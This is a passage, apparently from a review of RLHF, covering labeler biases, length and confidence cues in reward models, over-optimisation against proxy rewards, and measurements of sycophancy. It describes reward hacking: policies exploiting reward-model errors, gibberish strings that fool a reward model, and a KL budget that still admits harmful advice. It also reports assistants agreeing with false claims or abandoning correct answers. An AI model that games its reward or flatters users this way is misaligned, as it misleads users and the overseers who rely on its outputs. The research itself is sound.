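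The agreement rates also suggest that the labelers shared a standard that differed from the researchers'. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two labelers agreed 46% of the time and two researchers 61%, but a labeler and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. Random choice would give 25%. If the labelers had applied the researchers' standard, only less carefully, they should have agreed with the researchers at least as often as with each other, as they did when judging cheerful text. The researchers labeled only about 100 examples per task, so this is only tentative evidence. Still, projects should compare their labelers with an outside standard, because agreement within a team can be high when everyone uses the same shortcut.

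### Confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how tone affects how well people detect errors. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious in some cases and authoritative in others. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the responses and were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The figures below exclude responses that refused the request.

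| Instruction to the model | Factually wrong, according to crowdworkers | Factually wrong, according to the researchers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The assertive responses contained the most errors, but crowdworkers marked the fewest in them. If all the crowdworkers' marks were right, the last column would approximate the share of errors they found. These shares are close to the lower three rows of the earlier illustration, where length overtakes correctness. The cautious responses had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their marks aren't a perfect standard.

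Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 to check a pair of responses for errors. At the median pay of just over £13 an hour, that works out at less than three minutes per pair, which leaves very little time to look up facts. The crowdworkers' general impression of a response also affected their specific judgements. When shown a response that belonged to a different prompt, they rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory. Asking about accuracy and relevance separately therefore doesn't guarantee independent answers. Asking about errors first may still help, because crowdworkers who had just looked for errors gave overall ratings that reflected those errors more closely.

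Overall ratings correlated with assertiveness (0.68), so a reward model trained on them could learn to score a confident tone higher. The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality rating. But the models also differed in their data and other training, so Hosking and colleagues call the result preliminary.

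### Tired or distressed labelers

A labeler may also notice fewer errors late in a long shift. Suppose labelers notice 60% of errors when rested and 20% when tired, and make half their comparisons in each state. The fitted reward is then the same as if they always noticed 40%. In the illustration, fatigue lowers the weight of correctness from 1.47 to 0.92 and raises the weight of length from 0.52 to 0.60.

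*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) treats a labeler's score for a response as dependent on the labeler's state, including stress and distress. The reward model therefore fits an average over all the states in the data. If working conditions keep pushing judgements in one direction, more data doesn't average the effect out, even when labelers work independently.

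Shared conditions can also make labelers' errors correlated, so each additional comparison adds less information. If the errors in any two comparisons have a correlation of 0.05, the average of 1,000 comparisons is about as precise as the average of 20 independent ones.

The paper offers a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data of its own. It acknowledges that most public evidence of strain among labelers comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with less from preference comparisons. The same workers may rotate between these tasks, which could carry the strain over. Outsiders can't easily check this, because public datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what a labeler saw earlier. A developer with those records could test for fatigue by showing labelers some of the same pairs at the start and end of a shift. Fatigue is a plausible source of shared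 error, but the size of its effect on RLHF data is unknown.

### How much of the reward is length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied length in three datasets whose preferences come from different sources. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to questions. Stack uses votes on technical answers from StackExchange. RLCD has no human labelers. A program asks a language model once for a good response and once for a bad one, for example by telling it to be unhelpful, and labels the first as preferred.

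The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset and optimised a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy against it with PPO. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each band before and after training. An increase within a band can't come from added length. The rest of the gain comes from the policy writing longer responses.

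| Dataset | Longer response wins in the data | Correlation of reward with length | Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 and 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 and 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 and 94 | 27% |

For WebGPT, almost all of the increase in reward came from longer answers. This estimate is uncertain because few responses from before training were similar in length to those from after it. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, but the share of the increase not due to length was still only 15%. Length accounted for less of the increase on Stack, partly because its answers were already near the maximum length before training.

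Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest score to answers of a chosen target length. Policies trained on this formula won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons with the starting model on the three datasets. Policies trained with the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

The judges were language models, which may themselves favour long answers. But picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave win rates of only 48%, 57% and 52%. For WebGPT and RLCD, those responses were longer than the ones from the policy trained on the formula, so any bias towards length in the judges can't fully explain that policy's success. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding by repetition and led the policy to write more descriptive text. Longer answers can be better, but the reward models gave little improvement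 over rewarding length alone.

WebGPT's labelers preferred longer answers only slightly, yet its reward model's scores followed length closely. Both can be true because the correlation between score and length measures how much of the variation in score goes with length, not how strong the preference is. A reward model that had learned only a 56–44 preference for length would have a correlation close to 1. WebGPT's reward model predicted only 61.5% of choices correctly, so it had learned little besides length that could affect its scores.

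The reward model's behaviour during training supports this explanation. On most comparisons, the gap it predicted between the two responses stayed near zero. In most of the comparisons it learned confidently, the longer response had won, and in most of its confident mistakes, the shorter one had won. It had apparently learned to favour length from a small number of easy examples, then applied that rule everywhere.

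### Changing one cue at a time

In ordinary data, a long answer may also be better informed, so a correlation between length and reward can't show which of these qualities a reward model responds to. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five cues: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user.

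GPT-4o wrote an answer, then rewrote it to strengthen one cue, for instance by adding technical terms. It then rewrote the result to remove that cue. Because rewriting can also change other qualities, the researchers compared the two rewrites with each other and not with the original.

The researchers made pairs for 100 questions per cue and had three people judge each pair. They judged the vagueness pairs themselves, and most of those pairs used questions about language research. They hired people online to judge the pairs for the other cues. These judges had to justify their choices and spent three to four minutes on each pair. The researchers then scored the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on an earlier version of the Skywork data.

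They measured how often the reward models favoured the version with the stronger cue, which they call skew, and how often the models disagreed with the majority of the human judges, which they call miscalibration. The table shows the skew for three cues. The middle column covers sampled training comparisons in which only one response had the cue.

| Cue | People chose the version with more of it | Response with the cue won in the training data | Reward models favoured the version with more of it |
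|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% | 65.5% | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | – | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 54.4% | 47.5% |

People strongly preferred structured answers, and so did the reward models. Most people rejected padding, but the reward models favoured it. The reward models showed almost no preference either way on jargon and had not learned how much people dislike it. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, and on an average of 39.4% across all five cues.

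Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated each cue with the choices. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so the model tended to favour responses with the cues, which people slightly disfavoured. Three commercial language models that judged the same pairs also differed from people, most on length and vagueness.

The human judgements in this test are probably more careful than much of the data developers buy. Someone who has four minutes and a short question, and who must explain their choice, can recognise padding but might miss it in a long legal answer near the end of a shift. The experiment shows that reward models give these cues more weight than attentive readers do, but it can't tell us how far hurried labelers rely on them.

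### People, data or reward model

The strongest evidence that a reward model's preference for a cue comes from people is that people also favor the cue when they choose between responses themselves, with no reward model involved. This evidence exists for copying and lists, and Hosking's experiment shows directly that an assertive tone hides errors from readers. To reduce a reward model's reliance on such cues, the developer needs to give labelers different instructions, more time or better tools for checking. It isn't clear that the preference for lists needs fixing, since readers may find them easier to use.

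The bias toward jargon seems to come from the composition of the data. People disliked jargon when nothing else changed, yet answers containing it won slightly more than half of the relevant training comparisons. This is probably because writers who know the subject tend to use technical terms, so the reward model can't separate the effect of jargon from that of expertise. The Skywork collection also combines several datasets made in different ways, and the method used to construct the pairs can introduce a cue.

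Length has more than one source. RLCD's preference for it can't come from labelers, because it has none. Singhal and colleagues tested the role of composition by discarding comparisons until longer responses no longer won more often:

- On Stack, the link between reward and length practically disappeared. The new policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model, and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. Here the imbalance in the data was the main problem.
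- On WebGPT, the link also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Without length it had almost nothing to go on.
- On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The reward model still found a way to associate length with quality in data balanced for length.

Some errors come from the reward model alone. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for meaningless text that scores well and found strings that a top-ranked Skywork reward model consistently scored above good answers from GPT-5. Random strings scored very low, so the model doesn't simply reward nonsense. No labeler would choose such text, and the model was trained on the carefully checked Skywork data, so better labels did not prevent the problem.

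Ziegler and colleagues had seen a similar failure in 2019. They rewarded text that a classifier of product reviews scored as positive, and without a KL penalty the policy produced incoherent strings of repeated words. The KL penalty normally makes such text unlikely, but it does much less to prevent padded or overconfident answers, because the reference policy already writes them fairly often.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

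When a reward model overrates a cue that people don't want, a developer can add training examples in which the response with that cue loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing comparisons in which neither response had a particular cue, had GPT-4o add the cue to the losing response, and kept the original winner. The method needs no new human labels, because a losing response should still lose with padding or jargon added. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each cue, mixed in some ordinary examples for the structure and jargon cues, and trained the reward models further on this data.

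| Cue | Change in how often reward models favoured it, in points | Change in disagreement with people, in points | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

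After the extra training, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. The models favoured padding less often overall, but they didn't clearly match people's choices on individual pairs any better. They already matched people on structure, so penalising it could only move them away. A developer therefore needs to measure what people want before choosing which cues to penalise.

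Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also reduced the reward models' biases. They favoured padded answers 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1%, and answers with jargon just over 23% of the time, down from 47.5% and close to the human figure. Their average RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

These results may overstate the benefit, because GPT-4o followed the same rewriting instructions for the training pairs and the test pairs. The reward models could have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon rather than jargon in general. Bharadwaj and colleagues also didn't train a policy against the corrected reward models, so they haven't shown that such a policy would write plainer or more specific answers. The method works only for cues that the developer has already identified.

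## What happens when the policy is optimised hard against the reward model

A reward model's mistakes do little harm until optimisation pushes the policy toward high scores. If the reward model badly overrates one response in a thousand, the policy seldom produces such a response before optimisation. Optimisation then raises the probability of the highest-scoring responses, whether they are good or merely overrated.

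### How selection favours errors

Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt, each with a true value of 1 or −1 with equal probability. The reward model adds an error that is also 1 or −1 with equal probability, independent of the true value. The error averages zero, and each response scores 2, 0 or −2.

The highest-scoring response has a score of 2 in 68% of cases, and its error is then always +1. In nearly all other cases the top score is 0, and the error is equally likely to be positive or negative. Selecting the highest-scoring response therefore gives an average error of 0.68 and an average true value of 0.68, so only half of the apparent gain of 1.36 is real.

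Gao and colleagues prove a more general version. If true value and error are independent and normally distributed, a response that scores c points above average has an expected true value that is above average by

c × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

Such errors make optimisation less effective but never harmful, because the expected true reward still rises with the reward model's score. The true reward falls only if the errors get worse as optimisation proceeds.

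The reward model can misjudge answers when the policy moves beyond its training data. Suppose labelers compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer ones. The reward model may learn to raise the score with every extra word, even at 1,500 words, when most readers have lost patience.

Both effects are forms of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about British monetary policy in 1975, and Keith Hoskin supplied the modern formulation in 1996. Gao and colleagues relate their results to four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018:

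| Mechanism | How the proxy fails | Role in the experiment, according to Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score contains noise, and selection favours lucky noise | Makes the true gain smaller than the proxy gain |
| Extremal | The link between score and quality weakens outside the training data | Probably the main reason the gold score falls |
| Causal | The score rewards a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it | Would look like the regressional effect |
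| Adversarial | The policy actively manipulates the proxy | Not expected from models as weak as those tested |

### The rise and fall of the gold score

To measure the curve, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and varied the size of the proxy reward models, which they trained on the gold reward model's comparisons. They optimised the policy against these proxies using best-of-n and PPO, with the KL penalty set to zero in almost all PPO runs. They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as d = √KL. For best-of-n they used KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 16 responses gives a KL of 1.84 and a d of 1.35.

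The gain in gold score then followed two simple formulas:

- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Roughly, a describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and b how much the proxy's errors lower it later. The second formula is not valid very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gain of b·e^(a/b − 1). The gain falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance.

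The next table illustrates this for best-of-n, using invented constants. Both proxies have a = 1, and the better one has the smaller b.

| n | KL | Gain in gold score, b = 0.3 | Gain in gold score, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 0.83 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.66 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.16 | 1.16 |

With the worse proxy, sampling 16 responses would be better than sampling 1,000. This would not be visible in the proxy's own scores, which rise whenever more responses are sampled.

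Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000. The test checked a prediction made in advance, though it raised the maximum d only from 2.4 to 3.2.

One prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The highest-scoring of 100 was a rambling description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, the top answer by proxy score was about potholes, and it also scored well on the gold model. The smooth curve appears only when scores are averaged over many prompts.

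PPO moved the policy much further in KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL is a poor way to compare how hard different algorithms optimise. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, though PPO's gold score was lower at first and then reached a higher peak.

### Larger proxies, more data and larger policies

In the PPO runs, the coefficient a could be held constant across proxy sizes, while the coefficient b fell steadily as the proxy grew. The peak is very sensitive to b. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.40 to 0.33 moves the peak from a KL of about 20 to about 58 and raises the gain at the peak from 1.8 to 2.5. Larger proxies also led to better gold scores under best-of-n.

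More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons for four passes gave the same gold score after optimisation as training for one, while a single pass over 8,000 improved it substantially. This fits the √log M law, which implies that a larger dataset can support a larger KL budget.

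Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy sooner. It started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence about today's far larger models.

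Newer reward models show the same problem. In the best-of-n test in *APLOT* (2025), several produced gold scores that levelled off or fell beyond a KL of 2, which corresponds to choosing from only about 19 responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models with n up to 405. The standard Bradley-Terry model gave its own picks the highest scores, but the gold model gave those picks the lowest. Each paper promotes its own new reward model, which came out best, so the evidence that older models are weak is more convincing than the size of the improvement.

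### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also suffers from overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

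With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a small β, most runs peaked after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model, when trained with IPO, showed little or no decline.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fits these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fits about equally well. The data are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow one particular formula.

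Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that the comparisons don't determine how much probability the policy gives to responses nobody judged. In a simple example, a policy starts out equally likely to give any of three responses, A, B and C. One labeler prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability of A and B, so it is at its minimum whenever the two are equally likely, whether the policy splits its answers between them or gives C almost every time. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, which leaves a lot of room for probability to move to text that nobody has judged.

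The training statistics don't show when this happens. Within a given model size, neither DPO's loss nor the accuracy of its implied scores predicted which policies GPT-4 would favour. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline either, so padding was not the only problem.

### Refreshing the reward model

If the trouble comes from leaving the training data behind, a developer can collect new comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would predict. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same, the final gold score is

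d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The extra term, b·d·log k, grows more slowly with each round. A second round adds 0.69·b·d, but a fourth adds only 0.29·b·d.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a small policy of 410 million parameters, proxy reward models of 70 million and a gold reward model of 7 billion. In each round, the gold model evaluated the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. The first policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, the policy's gold score stayed positive in that range, however the researchers combined the data. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

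Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. Part of that advantage must come from more data, since the fourth reward model was trained on four times as many comparisons as the first. But the policy also improved when the researchers used only the newest comparisons, which kept the amount constant, so fresh comparisons were useful because of the responses they covered.

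The choice of starting policy mattered just as much. The most reliable approach was to restart from the supervised model in every round and train it with the improved reward model. Continuing from the previous round's policy, as Gao's calculation assumes, worked worst because a policy could not recover once it had over-optimised. The diminishing returns match Gao's formula, but developers should not rely on it to plan a series of rounds.

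Fresh labels also correct only the errors that the judge can see. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other can settle on shared blind spots. Wolf and colleagues could not have observed this in their experiment, because its gold model was right by definition.

### What a KL budget leaves open

The KL penalty is the standard protection, and stopping early serves the same purpose. The two were nearly equivalent in Gao's PPO runs. At a given KL, a run with a penalty reached a higher proxy score than one without, but its gold score was not measurably higher. The penalty only made the policy settle at a lower KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

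To stop optimising when the true reward peaks, the developer needs judgements from outside the reward model, such as labelers' comparisons of responses from two checkpoints. Detecting a win rate of 52% instead of 50%, at two standard errors, takes about 2,500 comparisons. At the illustrative price of $3.88 per comparison, that costs about $9,700 for each pair of checkpoints, and the result is no more reliable than the labelers' judgement.

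A more basic objection is that a limit on KL restricts how far the policy moves but not what kind of change it makes. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes increase KL without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain kind of harmful advice once in 1,000 answers. Raising this to one in ten produces a KL of 0.37, less than picking the best of four responses does. Making every token of a long, harmless phrasing slightly more probable can produce a far larger KL if the policy uses that phrasing often.

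The KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies can then obtain arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model they started from.

For example, suppose the reward model's errors exceed t points with probability 1/t² under the reference policy. Errors above 10,000 points then occur once in 100 million responses. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time raises its average reward by at least about 100 points, at a KL of only 0.13. If it instead produces errors above a million points in 0.1% of its answers, it gains at least about 1,000 points at a KL of only 0.02, and almost all its answers are exactly as useful as before. If the errors follow a normal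 distribution with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 100 points from them requires a KL of at least 5,000.

Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models and found results consistent with light-tailed errors. The catastrophic case is therefore a mathematical possibility for future reward models, not an observed failure of present ones. Errors that grow steadily as responses move away from the training data are enough to cause ordinary over-optimisation, even without heavy tails.

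### Several reward models and cautious scores

Another remedy uses the fact that separately trained reward models make partly different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that optimising a policy against one reward model may not improve its score from another trained on the same data. Part of the gain is thus peculiar to a single model. An ensemble combines the scores of several models, either by averaging them or, more cautiously, by taking the lowest. An invented example with three reward models shows the difference:

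| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Correct but padded | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Strange phrase | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 |

Selecting by Model 1's score alone would favour the strange phrase. Averaging the three models' scores narrowly avoids it, and using the lowest score rules it out by a clear margin. But both rules select the padded answer, because all three models score padding too highly.

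Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation, and that they worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some kinds of reward hacking survived even then because every member made similar errors, and adding members can't remove a bias that they all learned from the same comparisons.

Taking the lowest score is one form of pessimism, which means lowering a response's reward when there is little evidence for it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites a proof by Zhu and colleagues (2023) that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant responses adequately. Pessimism can also underrate an excellent answer that is unusual, because its reward may be uncertain.

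Ensembles need several reward models in memory during training. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that use less memory, either by putting several scoring layers on one shared network or by averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the scores or parameters of reward models from successive rounds did no better overall than using the latest model. With proxy reward models of 160 million parameters, taking the average or the lowest score became more useful, and both methods came close to the result of pooling all the comparisons.

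### Forecasting the effect of an edit

Developers who find a bias usually edit the reward model, for example by penalising length or retraining it on better data, and then need an expensive training run to learn what the edit does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, propose a calculation that needs no such run. The developer samples about 16 responses per prompt from the current policy, scores them with the old and the new reward model, and calculates

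predicted change in a feature ≈ κ × covariance of the feature with the change in score

for each prompt, then averages over prompts. The factor κ reflects how far training moves the policy.

Suppose four responses have 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and only the two longer ones contain headers. An edit adds 1 point to the score of responses with headers. It doesn't score length directly, but the covariance between word count and the change in score is +50, so the forecast is that responses will get longer.

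Wang and colleagues tested this on a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. They changed how much the reward model rewarded headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources, and fixed their forecasts of the effects before starting 54 training runs. Two of the eight edits made responses run on to the length limit, so the team excluded them under a rule set in advance. For the other six, the forecasts gave the right direction for all 20 changes on which they were consistent across starting points, and explained 82% of the standardised change in headers, list markers and length. A calculation based only on the reward for each formatting feature explained 50%, and almost none of the change in length.

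The 82% figure uses values of κ fitted to the same runs. A stricter test applied those values unchanged to three real replacements of the reward model, and the forecast explained 66%. That is accurate enough to reject a bad edit before starting a run.

Forecasting quality is harder. Wang and colleagues also predicted how each edit would change the gap between the proxy score and a gold score. After 20 to 30 steps, the predicted and observed rankings of the six edits had a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200 the correlation was −0.77, so the order had largely reversed, and a developer who had chosen among these edits after a short trial would have chosen badly. The three real replacements kept their order throughout, perhaps because none of them lowered the reward for headers, and the policy moved furthest after edits that did. Wang and colleagues recommend monitoring the KL divergence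 and repeating the calculation at a later checkpoint.

PPO-like training also stayed far from the ideal policy in these runs. In theory κ should reach 1/β, which was 200 here, but the fitted values were between 41 and 49. In a separate test with three values of β, the policy initially responded to an edit about equally at each value, and a smaller β only let the response continue for longer. A weak penalty may therefore look harmless early in training.

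### From gold models to human judges

Nearly all these measurements use a model as the judge. The rise and fall probably carries over to human judges, because it appears with different gold models and with GPT-4, and Rafailov and colleagues note that a user study by Dubois and colleagues, *AlpacaFarm*, also found it. But there is no reason to expect the fitted constants to carry over, or a human curve to peak at the same KL.

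Gold models resemble labelers on ordinary text. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) trained one on human comparisons, and it predicted 75.2% of the held-out choices. That is close to the best one could hope for, since InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But the test pairs are ordinary responses, and over-optimisation produces unusual ones. On the riddle, Gao's gold model scored the pothole answer slightly above "A sponge", which few people would do.

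Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. But the size difference doesn't make the two models' errors independent, so a policy can exploit a weakness they share without lowering the gold score. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, all three replacement reward models led to longer and more heavily formatted responses, and the gold score rose at first. Part of that rise could come from a bias shared by the replacement and gold models. The gold score came from two Skywork models, and Bharadwaj and colleagues had found that reward models trained on earlier Skywork data favour padding that readers dislike.

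Human judges can also make mistakes, which no gold-model experiment captures. If the policy learns a behaviour that judges wrongly reward, such as agreeing with a mistaken user, the proxy score and the judges' approval can both rise while the answers get worse.

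## How reward for agreement produces sycophancy

People may also reward an answer for agreeing with the user, even when agreement makes the answer worse. Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied view, or praising the user, when accuracy or sound judgement doesn't support doing so. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra raised sycophancy in 2021 as a risk of training models for human approval, and researchers at Anthropic measured it a year later.

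### Agreement, surrender and praise

Most tests look for one of three behaviours:

- Agreeing with a false claim: a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think so, and the model confirms it.
- Giving up a right answer: the user replies to a correct answer with "Are you sure?", and the model apologises and switches to a wrong one.
- Undue praise: the model judges a poem more favourably because the user says they wrote it.

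Agreement isn't sycophantic when the user is right, and a model that drops a wrong answer after a challenge has improved. In their benchmark SycEval, Fanous and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish between regressive changes, where a right answer becomes wrong, and changes where a wrong answer becomes right. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) count as sycophancy only agreement with a false belief that the user has signalled, and exclude mistakes that the model would make without the hint.

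Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford use the word "sycophancy" more broadly, to include social sycophancy, in which a model protects the image users want to have of themselves. The model may offer comfort where advice is needed, or accept a user's one-sided account of a quarrel. These cases are harder to score because there is often no correct answer to compare with.

### The first measurements

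*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) measured how often models chose answers that matched a user's views. In its multiple-choice questions, users first described themselves and their views on politics, philosophy or language research. A model that ignored the user would match their view about half the time. Models trained with RLHF matched it more often, and larger models more often than smaller ones. Many of the questions have no agreed answer, so the test shows that models adapt to the user but not that they give up the truth to do so.

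Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, moved to free-form answers and to assistants that people were actually using. They tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in four situations:

| What the user does | What the assistants did |
|---|---|
| Says they like, dislike or wrote a poem, argument or mathematical solution | Gave more positive feedback on texts the user liked or had written, and more negative feedback on texts the user disliked |
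| Challenges a correct answer | Often apologised, and sometimes changed to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
| Suggests a wrong answer while admitting doubt | Became less accurate, by up to 27% for Llama 2. GPT-4 was the least affected |
| Attributes a famous poem to the wrong poet | Often repeated the error, although they could name the real poet when asked |

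The assistants gave way even when they had stated high confidence in their first answer. This is strong evidence that sycophancy was common in the assistants of 2023. But all five had been trained on human feedback, so the tests had no comparison group to show whether the feedback caused it.

### What people's comparisons reward

Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used GPT-4 to describe how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to predict the labelers' choices from these features. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

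With other features held equal, a single feature raised a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to as much as about 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features. Labelers also rewarded truthfulness, so endorsing a false belief can raise or lower a response's chance of being preferred, depending on whether the gain from agreeing outweighs the loss from being untrue.

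To see which effect is stronger, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared persuasive responses that agreed with the user to bare corrections and to corrections that also explained the mistake. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the agreeing response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time.

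Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They hadn't written the prompts, so they had no belief to defend unless they shared the misconception. Some of their errors therefore look like the blind spots described earlier.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n selection with the model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but the reduction was larger when the conversation began with a request for truthful answers. During reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repetition of errors about poems both increased. In a harder test, the researchers drew 4,096 responses per misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the responses selected by the Claude 2 reward model were sycophantic, whereas a perfect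 judge's selections would have been sycophantic about 25% of the time. The reward model therefore often selected a sycophantic response when a truthful one was available.

### From labelers' tilt to a reward gap

These results are mixed, and Shapira and colleagues offer an account of when optimisation increases sycophancy and when it reduces it. When a user states a false belief in a prompt, a response can either agree with it or correct it. Only mixed pairs, with one response of each kind, can show how people value agreement against correction.

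Let P be the probability that labelers choose the agreeing response in a mixed pair. The labelers' tilt is the average of

log(P / (1 − P))

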